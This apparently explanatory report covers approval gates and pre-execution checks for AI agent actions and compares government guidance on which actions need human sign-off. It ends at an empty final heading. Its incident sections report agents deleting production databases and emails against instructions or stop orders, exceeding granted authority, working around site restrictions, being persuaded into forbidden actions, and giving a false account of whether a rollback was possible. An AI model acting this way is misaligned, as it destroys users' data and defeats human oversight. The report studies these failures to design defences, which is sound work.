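# Approval Gates and Pre-Execution Checks for AI Actions in Government, Cloud, Procurement and Smart-City Systems

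## How a gate stops an action before it runs

A gate is a control that an action must pass before it takes effect. It allows the action, denies it, or holds it, usually until a person decides. Gates are much older than AI. Many organisations, for example, require more than one employee to approve a large payment. Gates matter for AI because some AI systems, called agents, choose and carry out actions through software tools. An agent with the right tools can change a government record, delete a server, place an order, or turn equipment on or off.

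An approval gate holds an action until one or more authorised people approve it. A pre-execution check automatically tests the proposed action against rules or the current state of the system. Many designs combine the two. They often apply the rules with a policy engine, which is software outside the AI model that receives each requested action and returns a decision.

Agents have deleted databases when nobody wanted them to. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database during a code freeze. The change wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions. In April 2026, another agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes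 PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Suppose such an agent had to go through a gate.

### From request to record

The agent first submits a request with fixed fields, because software cannot reliably test a free-text sentence such as "clean up the old database" against a rule. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue more generally that interactions between a model and its tools stay brittle when they rely on free-form prompting. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a request for a tool that permanently deletes a transaction record. The request contains the tool's name, its arguments, a justification, and a key that identifies the request so that a retry does not run the deletion twice. The same format would work for deleting a database, with the arguments specifying which one.

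The request goes to a gateway, a server that the application's operator controls and that sits between the agent and the application. In the OpenPort design, the gateway runs its checks in a fixed order. It checks the caller's credential, then the network address, then the number of recent requests. Next, it confirms that the agent's permissions cover this tool and that policy allows these arguments. Finally, it looks up which organisation owns the target instead of relying on what the request states. Every check must pass, and a missing permission counts as a refusal. The first check to fail determines the error code, so an operator can tell an expired credential from a forbidden target.

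An agent can send a correctly formatted request that it has no right to make. UT Austin's lecture therefore separates the format of a request from whether the objects it names exist, whether this agent may ask for this effect, and whether a person has accepted it.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, expresses the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

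T stands for the tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the state at run time and P for the policy in force. PROMPT means the action is held. Because the state is an input, the same request under the same policy can get a different answer an hour later, for example if the database has started to receive live traffic.

The order of the rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which deny rules come first and nothing overrides them. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and everything else goes to a person, including cases that nobody foresaw. For databases, a deny rule might cover the only copy of the production data, and an allow rule might cover a scratch copy that the agent made that morning. Most of the difficult requests would fall between the two and go to a person.

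When an action is held for approval, the system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves a snapshot of the complete call, including its arguments and risk assessment, and sends a request to the approver. The agent receives a notice that approval is pending and can continue with other work. If the approver agrees, the system runs the saved call unchanged. If not, the agent receives a refusal with the approver's reason. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar mechanism, in which the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and later resumes from its saved state.

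A separate process, with its own credentials, then carries out the deletion. Zhu and colleagues treat the draft of an action and its execution as separate objects, and a request to change anything produces only a draft unless the operator has explicitly enabled automatic execution. The gateway logs each action it allows or denies, and each one that fails. The system in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) also signs each record cryptographically, and it took a median of 53 milliseconds to make a decision over 1,000 measurements. The automatic part of a gate therefore takes very little time, and the delay comes from waiting for people.

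UT Austin's lecture adds a receipt, which lists the predicted effects alongside those that software observes in the target system after the action runs. The receipt uses these observations because an agent's own account is not evidence. For example, the Replit agent said a rollback was impossible, but the restore then worked.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a gate

An instruction such as "ask before deleting" is much simpler to add than a gate, but it is only more text for the model to process, and no mechanism stops the action if the model fails to follow it. The instruction can also be lost from the agent's working memory. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that the software compacted the agent's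 working memory to make room. By her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, the compaction lost her instruction and the agent began deleting emails.

An agent can also break rules whose text it still has. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that when he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the specific safety rules it had broken. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of test runs. In Leong's *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), models under an explicit ban issued a delete call in 1.76% of 7,500 trials that also exposed them to misleading instructions. The two rates measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading, but even the lower one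 is too high for an action that a company could not recover from. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes the company as saying the real-world impact was minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of the behaviour consisted of working around a restriction instead of stopping.

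*Before the Tool Call* offers the most direct comparison. It reports a test that offered people a $5,000 bounty to talk an agent into forbidden actions. Under a permissive policy, attackers persuaded the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy enforced by software outside the model, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. This difference is somewhat expected, because a rule enforced in code can block an action even when an attacker has persuaded the model to try it. The result does not settle how a gate performs when its policy must allow some deletions and block others.

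Enforcement outside the model fails if the agent can bypass it. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it used a root API token, a credential with very broad powers. The infrastructure provider, Railway, received a valid token and carried out the call. A policy engine in front of the agent's official tools would not have helped, because an agent with such a token can send the request directly. The process that executes approved actions must therefore hold any credential that can delete a database, and the agent must not be able to read it. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, extends the rule to helper agents and code that a system creates while running. These start with no privileges, so newly written code does not automatically get database credentials. Song also forbids using another tool or agent to get around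 a denial.

Where a check sits also affects which actions it can stop. In OpenAI's toolkit, the checks on incoming requests run only for the first agent in a chain, so the company advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that checks on tool calls may miss some routes to a resource. It describes systems that work at a lower level, for instance by intercepting a browser's web requests.

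A gate must also establish what an action will actually affect. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live files. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. The stated purpose was harmless, and a gate that checked only the folder names could well have allowed the clean-up. ZTAC, a system in the access-control survey, addresses this by identifying the true target before the decision, then confirming when the operation runs that it reaches the same target.

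### Tying an approval to one exact action

An engineer's approval of the held request to delete the database is close to worthless if it covers only "the clean-up" or "the deployment". A deployment can include new code, new settings and a migration, which changes the structure of a database and may remove whole tables. When a person approves the goal and the agent then starts work with production credentials, the agent chooses the targets, the values and the means of undoing the action during execution, after anyone's only chance to object. The command in the Replit case had an ordinary name, "db:push", and no human saw the exact migration before it ran.

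In UT Austin's lecture, the agent first prepares the full action, without the power to execute it, and the person then approves that exact action. The software creates an approval record with a hash of the action, the approver's authenticated identity, the time of issue, an expiry time 15 minutes later, and a nonce, which is a random value that works only once. A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. If the engineer approved the deletion of "orders-test" and the agent submits "orders-prod", the hashes do not match and the gate blocks the deletion.

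Zhu and colleagues define their version as

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

where t is the tool, x the arguments and I(t, x) the server's own summary of the impact. C puts all of this into one standard format, so that two identical requests cannot differ merely in the order of their fields, and H is the hash function. Including the impact ties the approval to the consequences as well as to the command. An optional extension covers changes in the target while the request waits. It takes another hash, of the target's state, and compares it with a fresh one just before execution, as a guard against a stale approval, one that was right when the person gave it but that later events have undermined. If the two differ, nothing runs and the agent has to prepare a new request.

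A single-use permit can be used twice if two copies of a request arrive at the same instant and the software looks up the nonce and marks it as spent in separate steps. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) prevents this by combining both steps into one indivisible operation. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, uses up the permit even when the tool fails. This is inconvenient, but a deletion that returns an error may already have removed something, so a person should check before anyone tries again. *Agenra* also requires the action to pass the ordinary policy, so a person's approval cannot allow what the rules forbid.

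These checks do not ensure that the decision is good. If an engineer approves deleting the wrong database, the hash will still match and the deletion will run.

### What decides how strict a gate must be

Reversibility is whether, and how easily, someone can undo an action. Blast radius is the set of systems, people or money that a wrong action could affect. Both depend more on the surrounding system than on the command itself. Deleting a database is reversible if a working backup exists elsewhere, but the call that erased the PocketOS data also erased the backups on the same storage volume. Designs such as OpenPort, which assign each tool a risk level in advance, have difficulty accounting for this because the same deletion tool may work on both a scratch copy and the production system. The impact summary helps compensate for this limitation.

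A fail-closed gate blocks the action when the check is unavailable or gives no answer. OpenAI recommends this when a review times out, and UT Austin's lecture warns against treating an operator's absence as permission. A less obvious problem is a check that runs but gets no information. If the gate looks up which services still use the database and the lookup crashes, an empty list does not prove that no service uses it. Song requires software to record "found nothing" and "could not look" as different results. Failing closed also stops legitimate work whenever the check stops working. For emergencies, UT Austin's lecture allows a "break-glass" route with stronger proof of identity, fuller logging and a review afterwards.

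A human in the loop must decide before an action runs, while a human on the loop watches it run and can step in. Being on the loop is far less work, but the person has to step in before the damage is done. Yue was watching when she typed three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but the agent carried on and she had to run to the computer to halt it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Watching is a reasonable control for actions that are slow or easy to undo, but deleting a production database is fast and hard to undo.

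### Four kinds of check

Human approval is the most familiar check. Government rules on agents rely on it heavily and often require more senior staff to approve riskier actions. A person can notice that a request makes no sense even though it breaks no rule. But people tire, and when they get too many requests they learn to click "approve" by reflex.

Checks on system state compare the action with current facts about the system, such as whether any service still depends on the database. Software can repeat these checks before every change to a cloud service, but it tests only the conditions that somebody thought to write down.

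When an agent buys something, the gate checks delegated authority (the maximum amount of an organisation's money that a named person or system may commit), the remaining funds, and any personal interest an official has in the supplier. Checking the funds is difficult because the balance changes with every purchase, including purchases by other agents.

Simulation and interlocks are used mainly for physical equipment. Before operators send a command to a power grid or a cooling plant, they can try it on a digital twin, a computer model updated with measurements from the real system. The closest equivalent for a database is a dry run, which shows what a command would change without changing it. An interlock makes an unsafe combination impossible whatever the command, so it needs no prediction. For example, an interlock can prevent a traffic signal from showing green to two streams of traffic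 whose paths cross.

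## Government rules on which agent actions need approval

Several governments have begun to set out which actions an agent may take alone and which a person must approve first. Most of these documents are guidance, so an agency can depart from them without breaking the law. Some call for a person to approve each risky action beforehand, while others call for an official to sign off once, before the agency starts using the system.

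### Six cyber security agencies on individual actions

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released in May 2026, gives the most specific advice on individual actions. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two partners from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. If the agent decided, a single mistake could cause both a harmful action and a failure to seek approval. For example, an agent that mistook live records for test data would try to delete them and conclude that the deletion didn't need approval.

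Operators should therefore sort the agent's possible actions in advance by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any high-impact action before it runs. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, letting data leave the network and deleting critical records. When a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer.

The agencies also recommend two tiers of approval. Several agents must agree on actions with moderate stakes, and high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. The agencies do not define "moderate" or "high", or specify how many agents should vote or whether they should run on different models. Using different models could matter a great deal, because copies of one model that read the same misleading document may well make the same mistake. The agencies also warn that a single compromised agent can exploit the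 way agents reach consensus. A vote among agents takes no staff time, but it is probably better at catching random slips than errors the agents share.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to quarantine any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. In their example, an agent that installs security patches can write to most of the file system. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Investigators need the logs to find out what an agent did, including whether it got past any other gate. A gate based on a general risk score might let such a request through, because clearing old logs is ordinary maintenance. The agencies also advise operators to run agents where the agents cannot write to the logs.

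The agencies also recommend checking an agent's permissions at every request. If software checks them only when the system starts, an attacker can later use a permission that is no longer valid.

None of this guidance is binding. The agencies "strongly recommend" their measures, and a disclaimer says the material is general and not legal advice. Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed it literally would have few high-stakes actions to approve, so it would not need much of the other guidance. The tiers would still help when an agent with a modest job unexpectedly attempts something serious, and they give some protection to organisations that use agents for riskier tasks than the agencies advise.

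### Singapore's levels of human involvement

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), last updated on 5 June, describes four levels of human involvement:

- Agent proposes, human operates. A person reviews and approves every action.
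- Agent and human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves. The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for example to delete a database or to make a payment above a set amount.
- Agent operates, human observes. The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

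The choice of level can determine whether a person must be involved. A $50 payment would need someone at the second level but might need no one at the third. To help organisations assess a use, IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood and lists factors for each.

The impact factors are the tolerance for error in the field, access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, the range of actions (above all, whether the agent can change data or only read it) and reversibility. An agent can rebook a meeting it booked wrongly but cannot take back an email to someone outside the organisation. An action is also hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as signing a contract does.

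Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to plan its own steps and with the complexity of the task and the surrounding system. It also rises if an outside company supplies the agent, since the organisation may then see and control less of what happens. Access to outside systems appears on both lists because an agent can leak data to an outside service, and text from outside can carry instructions that mislead the agent.

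IMDA does not weight these factors or provide a formula for turning them into a level, so two agencies could assess the same agent in good faith and assign it different levels.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorted types of IT requests into three tiers by scoring them on similar factors: how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, are in the lowest tier. The agent handles these with the user who made the request, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security and permissions. However, the lowest tier also includes "access requests", which seem hard to distinguish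 from permission changes, so the level of human control depends largely on how the company labels each request.

Approvals can also differ in how long they last. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a type of command can last for the whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can prompt for approval again.

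Whatever the level, IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. It suggests four kinds: high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments; unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job; and limits that users set for themselves. Read literally, this would require human approval for every payment and outgoing message, which is hard to reconcile with the third level, where only payments above a limit need approval. Organisations have to resolve this conflict themselves.

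Under the framework, approval requests should also be short and make the risk clear, instead of presenting the approver with long logs. The approver may need to edit a complicated plan rather than simply accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason. The system should deny an action if the approver is unreachable or if no approval policy covers it. IMDA prefers enforcing approvals in the system itself, where possible, rather than through a prompt.

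Two of the case studies come from Singapore's own public sector. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, gave its developers coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems, and the agents could not connect to outside tool servers. These limits reduced the damage an agent could do before anyone had to approve anything. GovTech later found that approvals were still a burden, so it let users run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where some commands need no approval. Developers presumably had fewer requests to read, but it is hard to tell whether safety improved because the case study gives no counts of errors before and after.

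In the other case, Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. One task was to help citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of tests, the agent entered personal details that the application did not need. It sometimes reasoned that it had to include everything it had received. An official who approved only the action "submit application" would miss this, so the official needs to see the contents of the form.

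The framework is voluntary. Its usual phrasing is that organisations "should consider" a measure, and it creates no penalty for those that do not.

### Australia's addendum for public agencies

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is written specifically for the country's public agencies. It separates the criteria agencies "must" meet from those they "should" meet, and this distinction matters for approvals.

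The "must" criteria require an agency to make a human accountable for its agents' decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires human oversight, but the human can be either in the loop or on the loop. Its notes on this criterion include a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, but they can intervene after the action has begun. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the addendum on 4 June, it also stressed that staff could watch systems in real time and pause or stop them.

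The Digital Transformation Agency addresses approval before an action more directly in its "should" criteria, where it advises agencies to maintain approvals for high-impact tools and build the constraints into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass approvals. An Australian agency could therefore meet every "must" on human oversight by having a staff member watch a screen, even for deletions as fast as the one at PocketOS.

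Even the word "must" has limited force here. The law firm Dundas Lawyers explains that an entity has to satisfy the required criteria to meet the underlying AI technical standard. But when the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released that standard, it only encouraged agencies to begin applying it. It describes the newer addendum as best practice guidance that agencies using agents "are expected to apply", which is stronger than a suggestion but still some way short of a legal duty.

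The mandatory requirements come from a separate government policy on the responsible use of AI. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies must check every new use of AI against set criteria during the design phase and document the result. The first new mandatory requirement starts on 15 June 2026 and the rest start in December 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). The assessment checks a project before anyone builds it, but does not by itself hold individual actions for approval once the project has passed.

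Australia and Singapore also differ on what an approver should rely on. The Australian addendum suggests that agencies record a model's step-by-step reasoning to explain its decisions. Singapore's IMDA warns that such reasoning may not accurately reflect why the agent acted. Even when the reasoning is persuasive, an approver should still check the facts of the case against other sources.

### "High-impact AI" in the United States

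US federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued it on 3 April. Like Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI, it sets mandatory requirements for agencies. It does not cover AI within national security systems, and its rules on high-impact AI exempt the intelligence agencies.

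The memo defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. This applies with or without human oversight, so a model that recommends stopping someone's benefits can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision.

OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact, including deciding applications for critical federal benefits, deciding whether someone remains eligible for them, and detecting fraud against government services. To rebut the presumption, an agency official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition of high-impact.

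Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and give affected people access to a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

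The memo therefore sets strict rules for approving a system but vague ones for approving its actions. It requires human "oversight, intervention, and accountability" suitable for the use, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. To justify some flexibility, a footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm and so cannot wait for a person. But the same wording also covers slow decisions about benefits, where waiting would usually be practical.

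A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from these requirements if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid.

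OMB's definition is still in use, but other bodies have since shaped how it applies. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised that some uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside the definition. These uses include support for evaluating applicants, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Whether a use is covered depends largely on the words "principal basis". If an agency can describe the AI's output as support for a decision, the extra requirements may not apply, even if officials nearly always follow that output.

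The Department of Homeland Security has also revised its AI directive. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, civil penalties or the denial of government benefits. But its chief AI officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements, including these prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The directive now requires human oversight for high-impact uses of AI, whereas the earlier version required it for AI used in significant or final agency decisions.

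M-25-21 classifies systems by the effect of their output, with little regard to whether they can act on it themselves. In the FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, calls for federal rules to make this distinction and proposes three levels. Advisory systems would only read and suggest. Bounded agents could take reversible actions in a confined environment. Agents that change important records or make decisions with legal or financial consequences would first need an independent evaluation and tested incident plans. Each agent would also come with a statement of its credentials and the actions it can take without approval. This could help approvers, who cannot tell from M-25-21's definition alone what an agent can do.

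### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, at least two people must separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the organisation using the system takes any action or decision based on it. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Each person confirming the match must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check that unlocks a phone.

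An explanatory recital makes the rule easier to meet by allowing one of the two people to be the system's operator and the two to work for different organisations. It can be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs. The article requires the checks to be separate but does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer. If the second person can see it, the second check could easily become a formality.

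The requirement for two people does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of this technology, so the rule could end up covering few of the identifications that matter most. However, the exception must have a basis in law, so an authority cannot exempt itself because it is short of staff.

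The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027.

### A benefits case under the different texts

Suppose a benefits agency uses an agent to handle a report that a recipient has moved abroad. The agent drafts a letter to the recipient, changes the address on record, suspends the monthly payment and deletes the case file. The table gives the most natural reading of each text.

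| Step | Six cyber agencies | Singapore | Australia | United States (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | No approval | None for the draft, but a person approves sending it | General oversight only | Usually not high-impact |
| Change an address | Depends on how the operator classifies it | A person approves if the record counts as sensitive data | Approval advisable if the tool counts as high-impact | Depends on whether the change affects a benefit |
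| Suspend a payment | If high-stakes, agents agree and a person approves | A person approves, as for other high-stakes decisions | Someone must oversee it, and prior approval is advisable | Presumptively high-impact, with human oversight but no fixed approval for each case |
| Delete the case file | A person approves | A person approves | Someone must oversee it, and prior approval is advisable | No specific rule |

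The letter is the easiest step to gate because a draft has no effect until someone sends it. An agency can let the agent write drafts freely and require approval before it uses the "send" tool. But if the letter announces the suspension, approving the letter in effect approves the suspension, and the person who checks its tone and spelling may not have the authority to stop a benefit.

The texts leave the agency the most discretion over the address change. A wrong address can send a notice with a deadline to the wrong house, and a fraudster might change an address to intercept someone's letters, even though a clerk can reverse the change in seconds. Singapore's factors would capture these risks if the assessor considered the consequences of the change as well as the database entry. Under the six agencies' tiers, the agency could rate the change moderate and let a second agent confirm it.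 That would help only if the second agent had separate evidence, such as a reply from the recipient, and didn't rely on the first agent's summary.

Suspending the payment affects the recipient most directly. M-25-21 presumes that a decision on continued eligibility is high-impact, so a US agency would need testing, a signed impact assessment and a route for appeals. The agency could still argue that reviewing a sample of suspensions each week was suitable oversight. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security could not deny a benefit on AI output alone without a waiver, but it is unclear whether a temporary suspension counts as a denial. Singapore's list includes making payments but not stopping them, although stopping one could count as a high-stakes decision or an action that may trigger liability. In the EU, the AI Act treats systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk and requires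 human oversight of them. The two-person rule would not apply because the agent does not use biometrics to identify anyone.

Guidance from the six agencies and Singapore clearly supports requiring human approval for the deletion. If the file includes the record of what the agent did, the rule on quarantining log deletions also applies. M-25-21 has no specific rule on deletion, but it leaves other federal requirements in force, including laws on when agencies may destroy records. An agency could also follow the top tier at Dayos and not give the agent a delete tool. This seems the better choice here, since case files rarely need to be destroyed quickly.

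Approving each step separately does not solve the problem created by their order. Suppose the report was false and the recipient never moved. The agent changes the address, so the letter goes to the wrong place. The payment stops, and the recipient does not know why. By the time they complain, the file that would show the mistake is gone, and the right to appeal is much less useful. Each approver could have made a reasonable decision on the facts in front of them. The six agencies warn about agents that chain actions in unexpected ways, and IMDA warns that early mistakes can spread, but neither gives a specific rule for approving a sequence. An agency could show the person who approves the suspension every earlier change the agent made to the case. It could also block the deletion automatically while an appeal is still possible.

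### Can agencies afford to keep a person in the loop?

All these approvals need staff. At FedInsider's Innovation Summit in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US officials disagreed about whether agencies have enough. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said cutbacks had left his agency without the people and contract support to keep a human in the loop. "I think that's untenable," he said, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

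Ajay Phogat, senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said a human "has always to be in the loop" and described this as his agency's approach. He also wanted clear policies and defined workflows before agencies went ahead with AI.

Rojas said agents should have minimal privileges and should not inherit those of the employee who uses them. He would let them run without a person only where the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a strong buffer zone between its internal network and the outside. FedScoop also reports that he called for more regulation of AI. His proposal is close to the human-on-the-loop model that Australia accepts.

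Taken literally, Phogat's "always" goes further than any of the official texts. IMDA states that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The six agencies stress human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, but they accept agreement among several agents when the stakes are moderate. Phogat's parent department, Homeland Security, requires human oversight only for high-impact uses. He may have meant that a person should stay responsible for the agent's work, which would be easier to achieve than having someone decide before every step.

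Neither official is reported to have given figures for how many actions agents propose, how long a review takes or how often reviewers find an error. Without these figures, it is hard to judge how much oversight the cuts have made impossible. Even where people still review actions, an approver with too little time may delay them without making them much safer.

Rojas's argument is strong for actions that are frequent and easy to undo. If staff had to approve every draft letter, they would have less time to review the suspensions. The argument is much weaker for deletions and for decisions that cut off someone's income, because restricted privileges do not stop harmful actions that the agent is allowed to take, and monitoring may reveal the harm only afterwards. The guidance also differs from Rojas on what to do when there are too few reviewers. IMDA advises that the system deny an action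 when nobody is available to approve it. An agency without enough reviewers would then have to accept a queue or give its agents fewer powers.

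## What human approvers catch, and where to set the risk threshold

Approval rules such as the six cyber agencies' tiers work only if the approver notices when an action is wrong. In recent experiments, people stopped from about one in seven to three in four dangerous requests. An organisation needs a rough idea of how often its own reviewers stop dangerous requests before it can decide which actions to hold.

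### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

A government system that predates today's AI agents provides a large count of errors made with and without human involvement. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people who had claimed unemployment benefits. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules written by the agency. It was much simpler than an AI agent, but it could go from flagging suspected fraud to seizing a tax refund without anyone making a decision.

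The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days on paper. If the claimant missed the deadline, MiDAS issued a finding that they had intentionally misled the agency. It also issued a fraud finding if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that any false information was unintentional. The software could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. After a fraud finding, MiDAS demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

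The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
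| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure that also circulates comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

According to the agency, people in most reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have owed the overpayment, but not the penalty.

The figures do not show what share of the errors investigators removed, which could be well above or below half. The agency did not refer cases at random, so investigators may have received stronger cases. The 44% also covers only the findings that investigators let stand, and the agency's announcement does not say how many cases they cleared. If 85% of the referred cases were wrong and investigators never cleared a real fraudster, they would have had to catch about 86% of the wrong findings to bring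 the error rate down to 44%. If the referred cases were stronger, investigators may have caught hardly any.

"Human involvement" could also mean very little, since staff who applied the same logic trees as the software would reach the same answers. In Kristen Mendyk's case, the fraud cases were opened under a staff login, but the records mark the decisions "batch", the label for an automatic step. Those steps took several seconds and ran between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still attributed the findings to an examiner. An examiner also opened the case against Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not answer the questionnaire. More than a year later the agency billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. The rule about unanswered questionnaires had decided her case.

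The most common error came from agency policy, so investigators who followed the policy would have repeated it however carefully they reviewed each case. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reporting partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, attributed 72% of reversals to averaging wages over a quarter. If someone worked in January and claimed benefits in March, averaging made it look as if they had earned wages while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this way of establishing that someone had worked. In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, so a phone call before the decision might have helped.

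A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision that the system recommended. Under its proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the system. Such a gate keeps a person in the loop but makes it easier to agree, especially for an examiner with a long queue.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and the state passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages for due process violations. Grant Bauserman had received a bill for $19,910 and protested in time, but the state still took his tax refund before the agency concluded that he had been eligible all along. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement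 in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), an appeals court granted two of the agency's supervisors immunity without deciding whether the forms violated due process. The court noted that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. So a right of appeal can protect officials in court even when the claimants never used it.

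### How often people approve an agent's requests

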